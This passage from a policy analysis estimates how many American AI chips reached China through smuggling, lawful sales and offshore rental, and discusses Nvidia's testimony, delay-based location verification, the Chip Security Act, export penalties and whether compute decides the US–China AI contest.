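The three estimates are closely related, which may partly explain why they look consistent. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale model from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical seller sells, the error carries over into the other two estimates.

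Epoch AI's figure triples from 2024 to 2025, mostly because the chips became more powerful. Epoch estimates that the number of chips rose from 169,000 to 280,000, and assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were B200s or the newer B300s.

Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz, which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers would produce such a gap if they declared the servers as something else on export from Malaysia. The $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents at about $18,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's Supermicro figures.

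Some of the gap may have innocent causes, since countries often differ in how they record goods that pass through a third place. The gap also covers only one route, and smugglers use others, including Thailand and Singapore. The trade data therefore makes a total in the low hundreds of thousands of chips quite believable, but it supports a million or more much less strongly.

### Lawful sales from earlier years

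China already had chips it had bought lawfully before the controls of 2022 and 2023. Grunewald and Fist cite 2023 press reports that ByteDance and Alibaba had ordered around 100,000 A100s and H800s.

The H20 came next. Reuters reported that Nvidia shipped a million of them in 2024, or about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that by April 2025, when the US government stopped the sales, China had imported nearly $18 billion worth, or 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 1.5 million H20s. These figures are firmer than any for smuggling, because Nvidia has to report its revenue.

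Epoch AI estimates that the alleged smuggling cases involve roughly a quarter as much compute as China had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025. This implies that legal purchases and domestic production supplied about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 660,000, which would be a little over a third of the total from all three sources. The share is about 20% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and nearly 60% at the high end.

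A large part of that 1.1 million is Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* includes Huawei's Ascend processors along with the H800, the H20 and AMD's MI308X. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Huawei has recently overtaken Nvidia in China.

Some of Huawei's processors contain parts that TSMC made for Sophgo, so the "domestic" figure includes chips made with parts obtained by deception. Grunewald and Fist calculated that TSMC's parts were enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million Ascend 910Cs, assuming that a quarter fail during packaging. The 910C is roughly comparable to the H100, so the scheme could in principle have supplied more compute than all the smuggled servers. But Huawei cannot have finished nearly that many by the end of 2025, because the 1.1 million total also has to include every H20 and H800, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory.

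### The routes in one unit

The best-known numbers for each route describe chips at different stages. The table converts them using the factors above.

| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 400,000 | 400,000 | Reportedly approved by Beijing in early 2026, mostly not delivered |
| B200s in Malaysia for ByteDance | 36,000 | 82,000–91,000 | Reportedly being installed in spring 2026 |
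| H20s, 2024 to April 2025 | About 1.5 million | 220,000 | Delivered |
| Smuggled chips, 2024 and 2025 | About 466,000 | 660,000 | Delivered, according to Epoch AI's median |

On these figures, the smuggled chips are worth more than the 400,000 H200s and at least seven times as much as the Malaysian project. Adding the rows together would be a mistake, because the smuggling figure covers chips accumulated over two years, the H200 figure is a possible purchase in 2026, and the B200s are not in China.

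The H200 figure falls the most when only deliveries are counted, from 400,000 to perhaps 40,000 that had reached the mainland by November 2026, based on Nvidia's accounts. Reuters' sources claimed that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong, but chips in a warehouse are not being used to train models.

None of these figures measures use. A smuggled server may be running in a data centre, waiting for a buyer or broken.

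The ranking also depends on what the chips are used for. The smuggled chips' combined peak speed is three times that of the H20s. For inference, where each H20 equals 1.2 H100s, 1.5 million H20s would equal 1.8 million H100s. That is well above the total for the smuggled chips, even if every one was a B200 equal to 2.5 H100s. Lawful sales have therefore contributed the most to answering users' questions, while smuggling has probably contributed more than lawful sales to training large models.

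### Which route was largest, and when

Until October 2023, lawful purchases were clearly the largest source of American AI chips in China. Nvidia could still sell China chips nearly as good as its best, and Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then.

Estimates of lawful sales and smuggling in 2024 are about equal in H100-equivalents. The H20s shipped that year were equivalent to about 150,000 H100s, while the median estimates for smuggling are 103,000 and 159,000. The ranges for smuggling are far too wide to show which route supplied more H100-equivalents, but lawful sales certainly supplied more chips.

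In 2025 smuggling almost certainly brought more compute into China than lawful sales did. China imported H20s equivalent to about 70,000 H100s before the US stopped the sales in April. The US allowed sales again in the summer, but China then restricted imports. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is 480,000 H100-equivalents, which would have to be nearly seven times too high for lawful sales to have supplied more.

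Offshore access is much harder to rank. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. That is an upper limit on China's use, because customers worldwide share that capacity. Individual projects are far smaller. The Malaysian B200s come to about 90,000 H100-equivalents. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites would add about 190,000 if they were the same mix as the missing ones, though reports connect only some of them to Alibaba. Chinese companies may well have gained more compute from renting abroad than from smuggling, but nobody has shown that they did.

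The data for 2026 are also incomplete, because Epoch AI's smuggling estimate stops at the end of 2025. The roughly 40,000 H200s that had probably reached the mainland by November equal about one month of smuggling at the 2025 rate. Smuggling may have slowed since 2025. Epoch AI notes that the authorities have disrupted several large operations, and that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall in 2025 when Washington allowed H20 sales again.

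FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, instead describes licensed H200 sales as adding to smuggling. H200 server prices in mainland China had tripled by October 2026, which supports that view because lawful deliveries had evidently not met demand. Licensed sales were probably the smallest of the three routes in 2026, but if the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right, they would exceed a full year of smuggling at the 2025 rate.

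### What Nvidia has said about smuggling

NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its chief executive long denied that anyone was diverting its most advanced chips to China. Grunewald and Fist quote the company's statement that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". In December 2025, Nvidia called a report of sham data centres for DeepSeek "farfetched".

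Nvidia's position became much harder to defend in November 2026, after new reports about Megaspeed and about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The chairmen of three House committees asked Jensen Huang a second time to appear, along with Nvidia's general counsel and the head of BIS. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) says the chairmen need to know "the full extent" of the risk to national security.

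Members of two House committees questioned Huang in private for about 12 hours on 1 December. According to a senior Republican, he "recanted" his earlier position that there had been little or no smuggling (Curi 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws GOP rebuke after 12-hour grilling*). In his prepared statement, which was more guarded, Huang wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that he believed Nvidia had followed the export rules.

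Huang repeated the admission in public two days later, telling the Senate Banking Committee that, "regretfully", he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips inside. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) notes that he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that he blamed a global supply chain with many tiers.

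Both of Huang's claims can be true, because others can divert servers after Nvidia lawfully sells the chips in them, though much depends on what the company knew.

NPR reports that Huang learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to examine some of its chips. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, yet in October 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it had found no reason to believe anyone was diverting its products there. A company can stop selling to a customer on suspicion alone, but Nvidia's statement did not suggest it had any. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

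Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Huang had answered most questions with "I don't know" or "I don't recall". Mast argued that those answers, if truthful, showed "willful blindness". Moolenaar, also a committee chairman, concluded that Nvidia "does not take national security considerations seriously".

Criticism in the Senate also came from both parties. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warns Huang that he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accuses him of lying to the public and to investors to justify selling chips to China.

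Huang did not give the senators a number, which McGuire (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the most important gap. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and that Huang's answers were "evasive and noncommittal". Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens, which the indictments had already made hard to doubt, but it does not narrow the estimates.

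Nvidia's sales records alone would not show how many chips have been smuggled. According to McGuire, Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies after Nvidia stopped selling to it. He wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre. They could then compare those numbers with the chips actually there, as the press reports did for Megaspeed, instead of guessing what share of smuggling has been discovered.

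## Detecting and punishing diversion

An audit of the kind McGuire wants usually begins after someone suspects diversion, and by then the chips are often gone. The House Select Committee on the CCP called American enforcement "largely reactive". Investigators tend to learn of a scheme after the smugglers have relabelled and shipped the servers, and then have to trace them back through shell companies and shipping records.

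### Why enforcement starts late

A manufacturer must decide whether to ship a server before anyone can know where it will end up, so it relies heavily on what the buyer declares. Megaspeed's history suggests that buyers did not always have to show much. According to McGuire, citing New York Times reporting, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singapore firm. Three weeks before that transfer, BIS had tightened its rules to block sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

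Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, which suppliers sent without a licence because the company was Singaporean on paper. Its accounts gave suppliers good reason to ask who was behind it, although a start-up with a large customer and borrowed money can grow that fast, and Megaspeed had both (the customer was Alibaba). McGuire thinks the case shows the danger of leaving export enforcement to private companies.

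BIS has few people to do its own checks. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff to cover all controlled civilian technology, and as recently as 2024 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress gave the bureau $191 million for the 2025 financial year and about $235 million for 2026. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants sent servers worth more than twice the 2026 amount to China in about three weeks.

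An inspector who reaches the right warehouse can still be deceived, as allegedly happened with the dummy servers in that case. Labels and boxes prove very little, so the inspector would need to switch the machines on and read the identity stored in each chip. This need not take long if the inspector checks a random sample of chips from the sales records. If a tenth of the chips sold to a site were missing, a check of 30 would have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one missing chip.

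### How a signal's delay limits a chip's position

Location verification is a technical way to check roughly where a chip is after it has been sold. The most popular version works remotely. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip replies with a message signed using a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The landmark server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took.

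Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the formula, which in simpler notation is:

r = ½ × t × κ × c

Here r is the greatest possible distance, t is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light and κ is the signal's speed as a fraction of c. The ½ is there because the message travels out and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance.

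If a landmark in Johor gets a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and 17 even over a radio link at the speed of light. Grunewald uses a similar Malaysian example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

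One landmark narrows the chip's location to a circle. With several landmarks, officials can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). The estimate is still rough because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delays.

Published figures for accuracy vary a good deal:

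- Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).
- Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometres).
- *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports 79 kilometres for a B200 with landmarks nearby and 298 kilometres for an older V100 whose nearest reliable landmark was farther off.

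Any of these would distinguish Johor from Shenzhen. They wouldn't reliably distinguish it from Singapore, but that hardly matters for smuggling into China. Northern Vietnam is harder because Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a 298-kilometre radius around it includes part of China. Sites this near the border need closer landmarks, or satellite signals that are difficult to fake.

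Location verification looks cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favoured delay-based checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites their estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good accuracy worldwide would take fewer than 500 landmarks. The chips would need only an update to their firmware, or built-in software. Engineers have already made a simple version work on H100s, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

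### Ways the check can fail

Whoever controls the building can add delay to a reply but cannot remove it. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a bad connection. This makes the check good at confirming that chips are where they should be, but poor at proving that a particular chip is in China.

A smuggler can unplug the chip from the internet or refuse to run the test. Investigators would then know which chips had stopped responding but not where they were, which would still be a large improvement. If thousands of Supermicro's servers had stopped responding within weeks of delivery, investigators would have had a reason to visit before anyone could set up a warehouse of dummy servers. But some legitimate data centres also stay offline for security, so a lack of response alone is not evidence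 of a crime.

Faking a quick reply is much harder. Someone would have to extract a chip's secret key and install it in a machine near the landmark, or find another flaw in how the chip identifies itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats large-scale spoofing as a theoretical concern so far. But a well-funded Chinese buyer would have a strong reason to try, and one successful method might work on many chips of the same model.

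Location verification can detect smuggling, but its largest gap is that it does not show who is using a chip. A chip that Alibaba rents in Johor passes the check without any cheating, because it is in Johor.

CSET concluded that the most effective system would probably combine these signals with a small number of physical inspections. The signals narrow down which sites to inspect.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

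Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705 in the Senate, H.R. 3447 in the House) in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the original bill as requiring "chip security mechanisms" on high-performance AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

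The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose, so the bill does not guarantee that any chip will ever respond to a landmark server.

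Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, noticed that "periodic" audits need not be surprise ones. If the operator knows the date, it can move equipment in or out beforehand. The Supermicro allegations make this a serious weakness, although Commerce could fix it by requiring short notice when it writes the rules.

The requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would do little about chips that smugglers have already taken to China.

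Alperovitch told the April hearing that chip geolocation was "the most promising near-term tool" against smuggling. He called the bill an investigative tool that would give exporters, and potentially BIS, more data about where chips go after sale. It is "not a kill switch", he wrote, and does not stop a chip from working in a forbidden place. On his account, the bill would shorten the time between a diversion and its discovery. BIS staff would still have to read the data and open a case, so the staffing problem would remain.

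### Objections from Nvidia and the chip industry

Nvidia has opposed such measures with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry is that any function that lets an outsider query a chip might also let a hacker or a government interfere with it. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, a lobbying group that supports the bill, says the bill's text rules out interpreting it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a set area.

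That addresses the fear of a compulsory off switch, but not all of the wider security objection. New firmware can contain mistakes whatever its purpose, and a database of where the world's AI chips are would interest spies. The seriousness of these risks depends on the design, because a signed reply to a timing message reveals much less than software that reports what a machine is doing.

The industry's case against the feasibility of chip tracking has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, recalled in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical talks with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker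 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000.

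Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a customer that refused. Voltgrid News cites a report that the identity check the tool relies on works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. If so, the tool would miss the H100s and H200s that appear in most of the American smuggling cases.

The $1 million estimate covers only the landmarks, so the full cost is harder to judge. It leaves out the work of enrolling buyers, investigating chips that don't respond and auditing offline sites. Even so, a single eight-chip Blackwell server was selling in China for nearly $3 million in October 2026, so the full cost would have to be very large to rival the value of the smuggled chips.

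Buyer trust is the objection I would expect to last longest, or so the history of the H20 suggests.

In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in that chip. CSIS asks whether built-in controls will preserve global trust in American technology. Supporters point out that under the bill companies, rather than the government, would prove where their chips are, and CAIS Action Fund notes that sites that stay offline could be audited instead. These provisions may not reassure buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, but for now those buyers have few other sources of chips as good as Nvidia's, which limits how much distrust can change what they buy.

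### The bill in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Politico, describes this as the first sign of his support.

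Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects all three measures to pass by the end of 2026. If the one-year deadline stays in the final text, Commerce could wait until late 2027 to require anything.

### Criminal and civil penalties

Finding diverted chips sooner would help most if the people responsible expected to pay for it. The Export Control Reform Act gives the government two ways to punish them:

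| | Criminal case | Civil case |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must prove | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | A violation, as more likely than not |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million under the Act | About $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Other consequences | Up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Loss of the right to export |

Alperovitch wanted BIS to make much more use of civil penalties, which require less evidence than criminal charges. Besides fines, he listed removal from government purchasing programmes and public naming as penalties that would hurt a company. This approach makes sense for an established manufacturer, but it would hardly affect a front company with no assets, whose owners can close it and register another. Prosecutors therefore still need criminal charges for the smugglers themselves.

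The committee argued that exporters neglect their checks partly because civil penalties have "tight statutory caps", but the cap is not tight for a large order. The law sets it at $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The failed Thai order in the Georgia case was worth about $170 million for 750 servers, of which 600 needed a licence. If all the servers cost the same, those 600 were worth about $136 million, and the maximum civil penalty for shipping them in violation of the rules would have been about $272 million.

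Suppose the seller would have made a 10% profit, or $13.6 million. The maximum fine is 20 times that, so a seller that cared only about money would lose on average if its chance of paying the full fine were above 5%. The committee's complaint applies better to other offences. A false statement to an inspector may have no transaction value, in which case only the lower maximum fine applies. The $1 million criminal fine is also small compared with an order of this size, although other federal laws let courts set higher fines and confiscate proceeds.

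Exporters have a weak incentive to check their customers, probably mainly because of what counts as a violation. Before November 2026, a seller whose Thai customer lied convincingly had generally broken no rule. A seller that asked more questions risked losing the sale and learning facts that would make it liable. BIS treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but has to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. Doubling the maximum fine would not strengthen the incentive much, but requiring specific checks would, because BIS could then penalise a seller for skipping them.

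### The Cadence settlement

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip design software, agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy and to pay more than $140 million to settle criminal and civil charges. Cadence had unlawfully supplied design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. According to the committee, the tools passed through fronts that included Central South CAD Center and Phytium.

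BIS valued the sales at about $45 million, so Cadence paid roughly three times what the tools were worth. The penalty was severe relative to the sales but mild relative to the company's 2024 revenue of about $4.6 billion. The sales took place between 2015 and 2021, and Cadence paid the penalty about a decade after the earliest ones.

The committee listed the case as a sign that deterrence is failing. The case's slowness is better evidence of that than its size. The possible $1 billion penalty against TSMC over the Huawei chiplets also suggests that existing law allows very large fines when BIS can establish a violation.

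### Personal certification by chief executives

Besides higher penalties and more staff, the committee proposed making chief executives answer personally for some exports. For licences involving military end users or other high risks, the applicant's chief executive would certify that:

- the application is complete and accurate;
- the company has conducted reasonable due diligence;
- its internal controls are reasonably designed to prevent diversion.

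Knowingly or recklessly making a false certification could lead to civil and criminal liability, including loss of export privileges. Chief executives of listed American companies already certify their financial reports in a similar way.

Because the proposal covers recklessness, a chief executive who signed without asking how compliance staff had cleared a suspicious buyer could be liable even without knowing of any smuggling. A chief executive whom a colleague had carefully deceived probably would not be. Supermicro's Charles Liang says the company was a victim, and under this proposal the argument would depend on whether its controls had been reasonable.

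The certification would accompany a licence application, so in April 2026 it would not have covered the usual smuggling route through Malaysia or Thailand. The November rule now requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to those countries. If BIS treated those licences as high-risk, the certification would cover the kind of sale that smugglers have relied on.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

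The Entity List covers only the firms it names, so an exporter can lawfully sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company. The subsidiary's ownership does not by itself create a licence requirement, though the exporter must watch for signs that the goods will be passed on to the parent.

BIS closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, counting their stakes together. A chip distributor owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would come under the same restrictions as its owners. BIS treated a large minority stake only as a warning sign that called for more checks, so listed companies could still avoid the rule by reducing their holding to 49%.

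The rule was in force for about six weeks. The administration then suspended it from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Under the suspension's terms, the rule returns after that date unless the government extends the pause.

The STOP Shells Act (H.R. 4530) would write the ownership rule into law, making it harder for the administration to set aside in trade talks. Supporters would see this as the bill's main benefit, though a president negotiating with Beijing might consider it the main drawback. The bill is not among the three that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence package.

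Neither the rule nor the bill would have settled the Megaspeed case, because the dispute there is over whether the company has a Chinese parent at all. McGuire points to another gap that they might also leave open. Aivres, the American affiliate of the listed Chinese server maker Inspur, was a primary supplier to Megaspeed. Companies could sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence because a sale inside the United States is not an export, and US controls do not prohibit such sales to Chinese firms.

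### A ban on sales to military end users

Alperovitch proposed a much stricter rule, under which the United States would prohibit supplying "electronics of any type" to Chinese military end users, with "no exceptions, no licenses, no workarounds". He gave Tencent as an example and cited the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies as evidence, but BIS uses a different list for military end users.

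Under section 1260H of the 2021 defence law, the Pentagon lists companies operating in the United States that it links to China's armed forces or defence industry. A listing harms a company's reputation and restricts its business with the Pentagon, but does not require exporters to get a licence. So Tencent could be on the list and still receive H200s that BIS had approved.

Under BIS's military end-user rule, a seller needs a licence to send certain goods to a Chinese buyer that it knows is a military end user, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS publishes a list of some military end users, but an unlisted company can also qualify because of its activities, so exporters have to check what a buyer does as well as whether it is listed.

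The effect of a ban would depend heavily on which list Congress used. A ban on the companies BIS has named would mostly make a probable refusal certain and extend it to ordinary electronics. A ban on the companies on the Pentagon's list would cut Tencent off from American H200s, near-threshold chips such as the L20, and the ordinary processors that run its games and messaging services. Many of those products have little to do with training AI models. Congress would also be basing a trade ban on a list that the Pentagon drew up for another purpose.

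Alperovitch argued that Chinese law can compel any company to help the military. If so, a list of military companies does not separate dangerous buyers from safe ones, and an unlisted company could pass its chips to a listed one. His argument better supports his broader demand that Washington license no advanced AI chips to China at all. A ban based on a list would still make it harder for known military suppliers to buy openly, but its success would depend on detecting the front companies that bought for them.

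## Why the witnesses said the chips matter, and where they disagreed

Tighter enforcement is justified only if it matters a great deal who has the chips, and the witnesses at the April hearing disagreed about how much it matters. Alperovitch thought compute would decide the contest between the United States and China. Mahmood worried more about the theft of American models and research. Chan thought that the export controls had helped, but that China was also competing in areas where the number of chips matters less.

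### Alperovitch's argument

The written statement by Alperovitch is a call to action rather than a formal argument, but it relies on four claims:

- Compute is the binding constraint on Chinese AI, the one shortage that more talent, data or money cannot make up for.
- The first country whose AI substantially speeds up its own improvement will gain a lead that others may never close.
- Chinese law allows the authorities to compel any company to help the military and the intelligence services.
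- Selling China advanced AI chips is therefore like selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race.

These claims give two separate reasons to refuse licences, and anyone defending chip sales has to answer both. If compute is scarce and an early lead lasts, an H200 helps China even when an online shopping company uses it. If the army can demand the chip, or the work done on it, selling to a civilian company does not prevent military use.

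### Is compute what holds China back?

Alperovitch's best evidence is a remark by DeepSeek's founder: "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." He took it from a January 2025 RAND commentary, so it was more than a year old at the hearing. But McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek again named compute as its biggest constraint in December 2025, in a technical paper on its V3.2 model. DeepSeek may be complaining because it wants the embargo lifted, but it is also admitting a weakness to its customers.

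The founder also said that DeepSeek needs "twice the computing power to achieve the same results" as foreign competitors. Alperovitch blamed this on its lack of the best technology. But a weaker chip mostly does the same calculations more slowly, so a lab that needs twice as many calculations probably has less efficient training methods too. Better research could fix part of that without more chips.

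The witnesses disagreed about whether China has enough money. Alperovitch wrote that it does. Mahmood listed capital, talent and semiconductors as China's weaknesses. Chan blamed both the controls and limited capital, and noted that Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire argued that Chinese companies spend little on data centres because they cannot get the chips to fill them. The orders of late 2026 support this, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent tried to buy more than $35 billion of Nvidia cards once a suitable one was available.

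Mahmood cited an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. McGuire puts the growth in compute for leading training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, by a rough calculation based on compute alone, a developer with a fifth of the compute would be about 13 months behind. Any single Chinese company should be further behind, because none has all of the country's chips.

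The actual gap is smaller. Mahmood put it at about seven months, citing Epoch AI. Chan wrote of "several months or more". Lohn (2026) estimated about half a year in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony given to another government commission two weeks after the hearing. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

Some of the difference probably comes from chips that an ownership count misses, such as those rented in Malaysia. The rest must come from something other than compute. Alperovitch therefore has good support for saying that compute is China's scarcest input, but not for his stronger statement that "It all comes down to compute."

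### A lead that may never close

Alperovitch calls the point at which AI starts to accelerate its own progress "recursive self-improvement". He expects that the first country to reach it will gain a compounding advantage, because better AI would do better AI research, which would produce even better AI. He gave no source for this.

American developers are trying to get there, as Lohn notes, and the process seems to have begun. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" that AI was already speeding up research at one leading lab.

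Chips would matter a great deal in such a race. According to Mahmood, experiments use the vast majority of the computing power at many leading developers. If AI systems take over more of the researchers' work, a lab will need chips both to run those systems and to run the experiments they propose. The country with more chips could then try more ideas at once.

Alperovitch's prediction that the lead would be permanent is less certain. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, which would slow progress and give others time to catch up. The leader would also have to keep its discoveries secret. If a spy copied the weights of the best American model, the American lead in software would disappear at once. China would still need chips to run the model for many users, so Alperovitch's case for chip controls would still hold.

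Chan and Lohn also doubt that Beijing is racing to build "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Chan wrote that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for it, even though companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. The risk remains, because a country can fall badly behind in that race without meaning to enter it, but it is less likely that China would devote every available chip to one enormous training run.

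### Military use

The claim about legal compulsion is well supported, within its limits. Mahmood cites Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. American regulators have acted on similar reasoning. The House Select Committee on China notes that the Federal Communications Commission revoked China Telecom's right to operate in the United States in 2021, partly because the company was "highly likely to be forced to comply" with Chinese government requests.

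Officials' power to compel is not evidence of how often they use it, or of whether they have used it to get AI computing. Alperovitch named no case of the Chinese military using American AI chips. The committee's closest example is Cadence, which supplied chip design software, not AI chips, to a military university. Chinese procurement records show restricted chips going to institutions with defence ties, but the stated purposes in the published examples are civilian.

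There is better evidence that the Chinese military wants AI. Mahmood cited CSET research that found the military was seeking AI for command, surveillance and targeting, including systems to detect American ships and submarines. He also wrote that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons systems powered by Chinese AI technology, though he did not say which chips that technology relied on.

Alperovitch gave the clearest example of civilian work reaching the Chinese state. Carson had asked whether China would be as careful as Anthropic, which had just withheld its Mythos model from the public because hackers could use it to find flaws in critical software. According to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Alperovitch replied that China already requires its researchers to report such flaws to the government before publishing them. If a Chinese company trained a model like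 Mythos on licensed H200s, the government could learn of the flaws the model found without using the chips itself.

The military argument is strongest when it rests on this kind of indirect benefit. Export controls are a poor way to keep a few dozen chips from an army, because a Chinese institute can buy that many from a local dealer. They are much better at limiting the supply of tens of thousands of chips for training a leading model. So the military argument, too, depends largely on how much frontier models matter.

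The comparison with rockets understates one part of Alperovitch's case. By 1962 the Soviet Union had already put the first satellite and the first person into orbit on its own rockets. China has no chip to match the H200, and McGuire expects Huawei to release one only at the end of 2027, so China stands to gain more from buying chips than Moscow would have from buying rockets. The comparison is also misleading, because the Soviet state was the only possible customer for a large rocket, while much of the demand for AI chips in China comes from companies that run shops, video apps and games. A ban gives those companies a reason to pay for a Chinese alternative.

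### Trade secrets, model weights and researchers

Mahmood's testimony focuses on what a spy could copy. His main example is Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft for taking more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential documents on AI.

The documents covered Google's own AI chips and the systems that make thousands of processors work together. Ding wrote about Google's ten-thousand-processor platform in a Chinese chat group, saying "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Like chip smuggling, this kind of theft can give a company more compute. A company that learns to connect its processors better gets more useful work out of the ones it has, without importing more.

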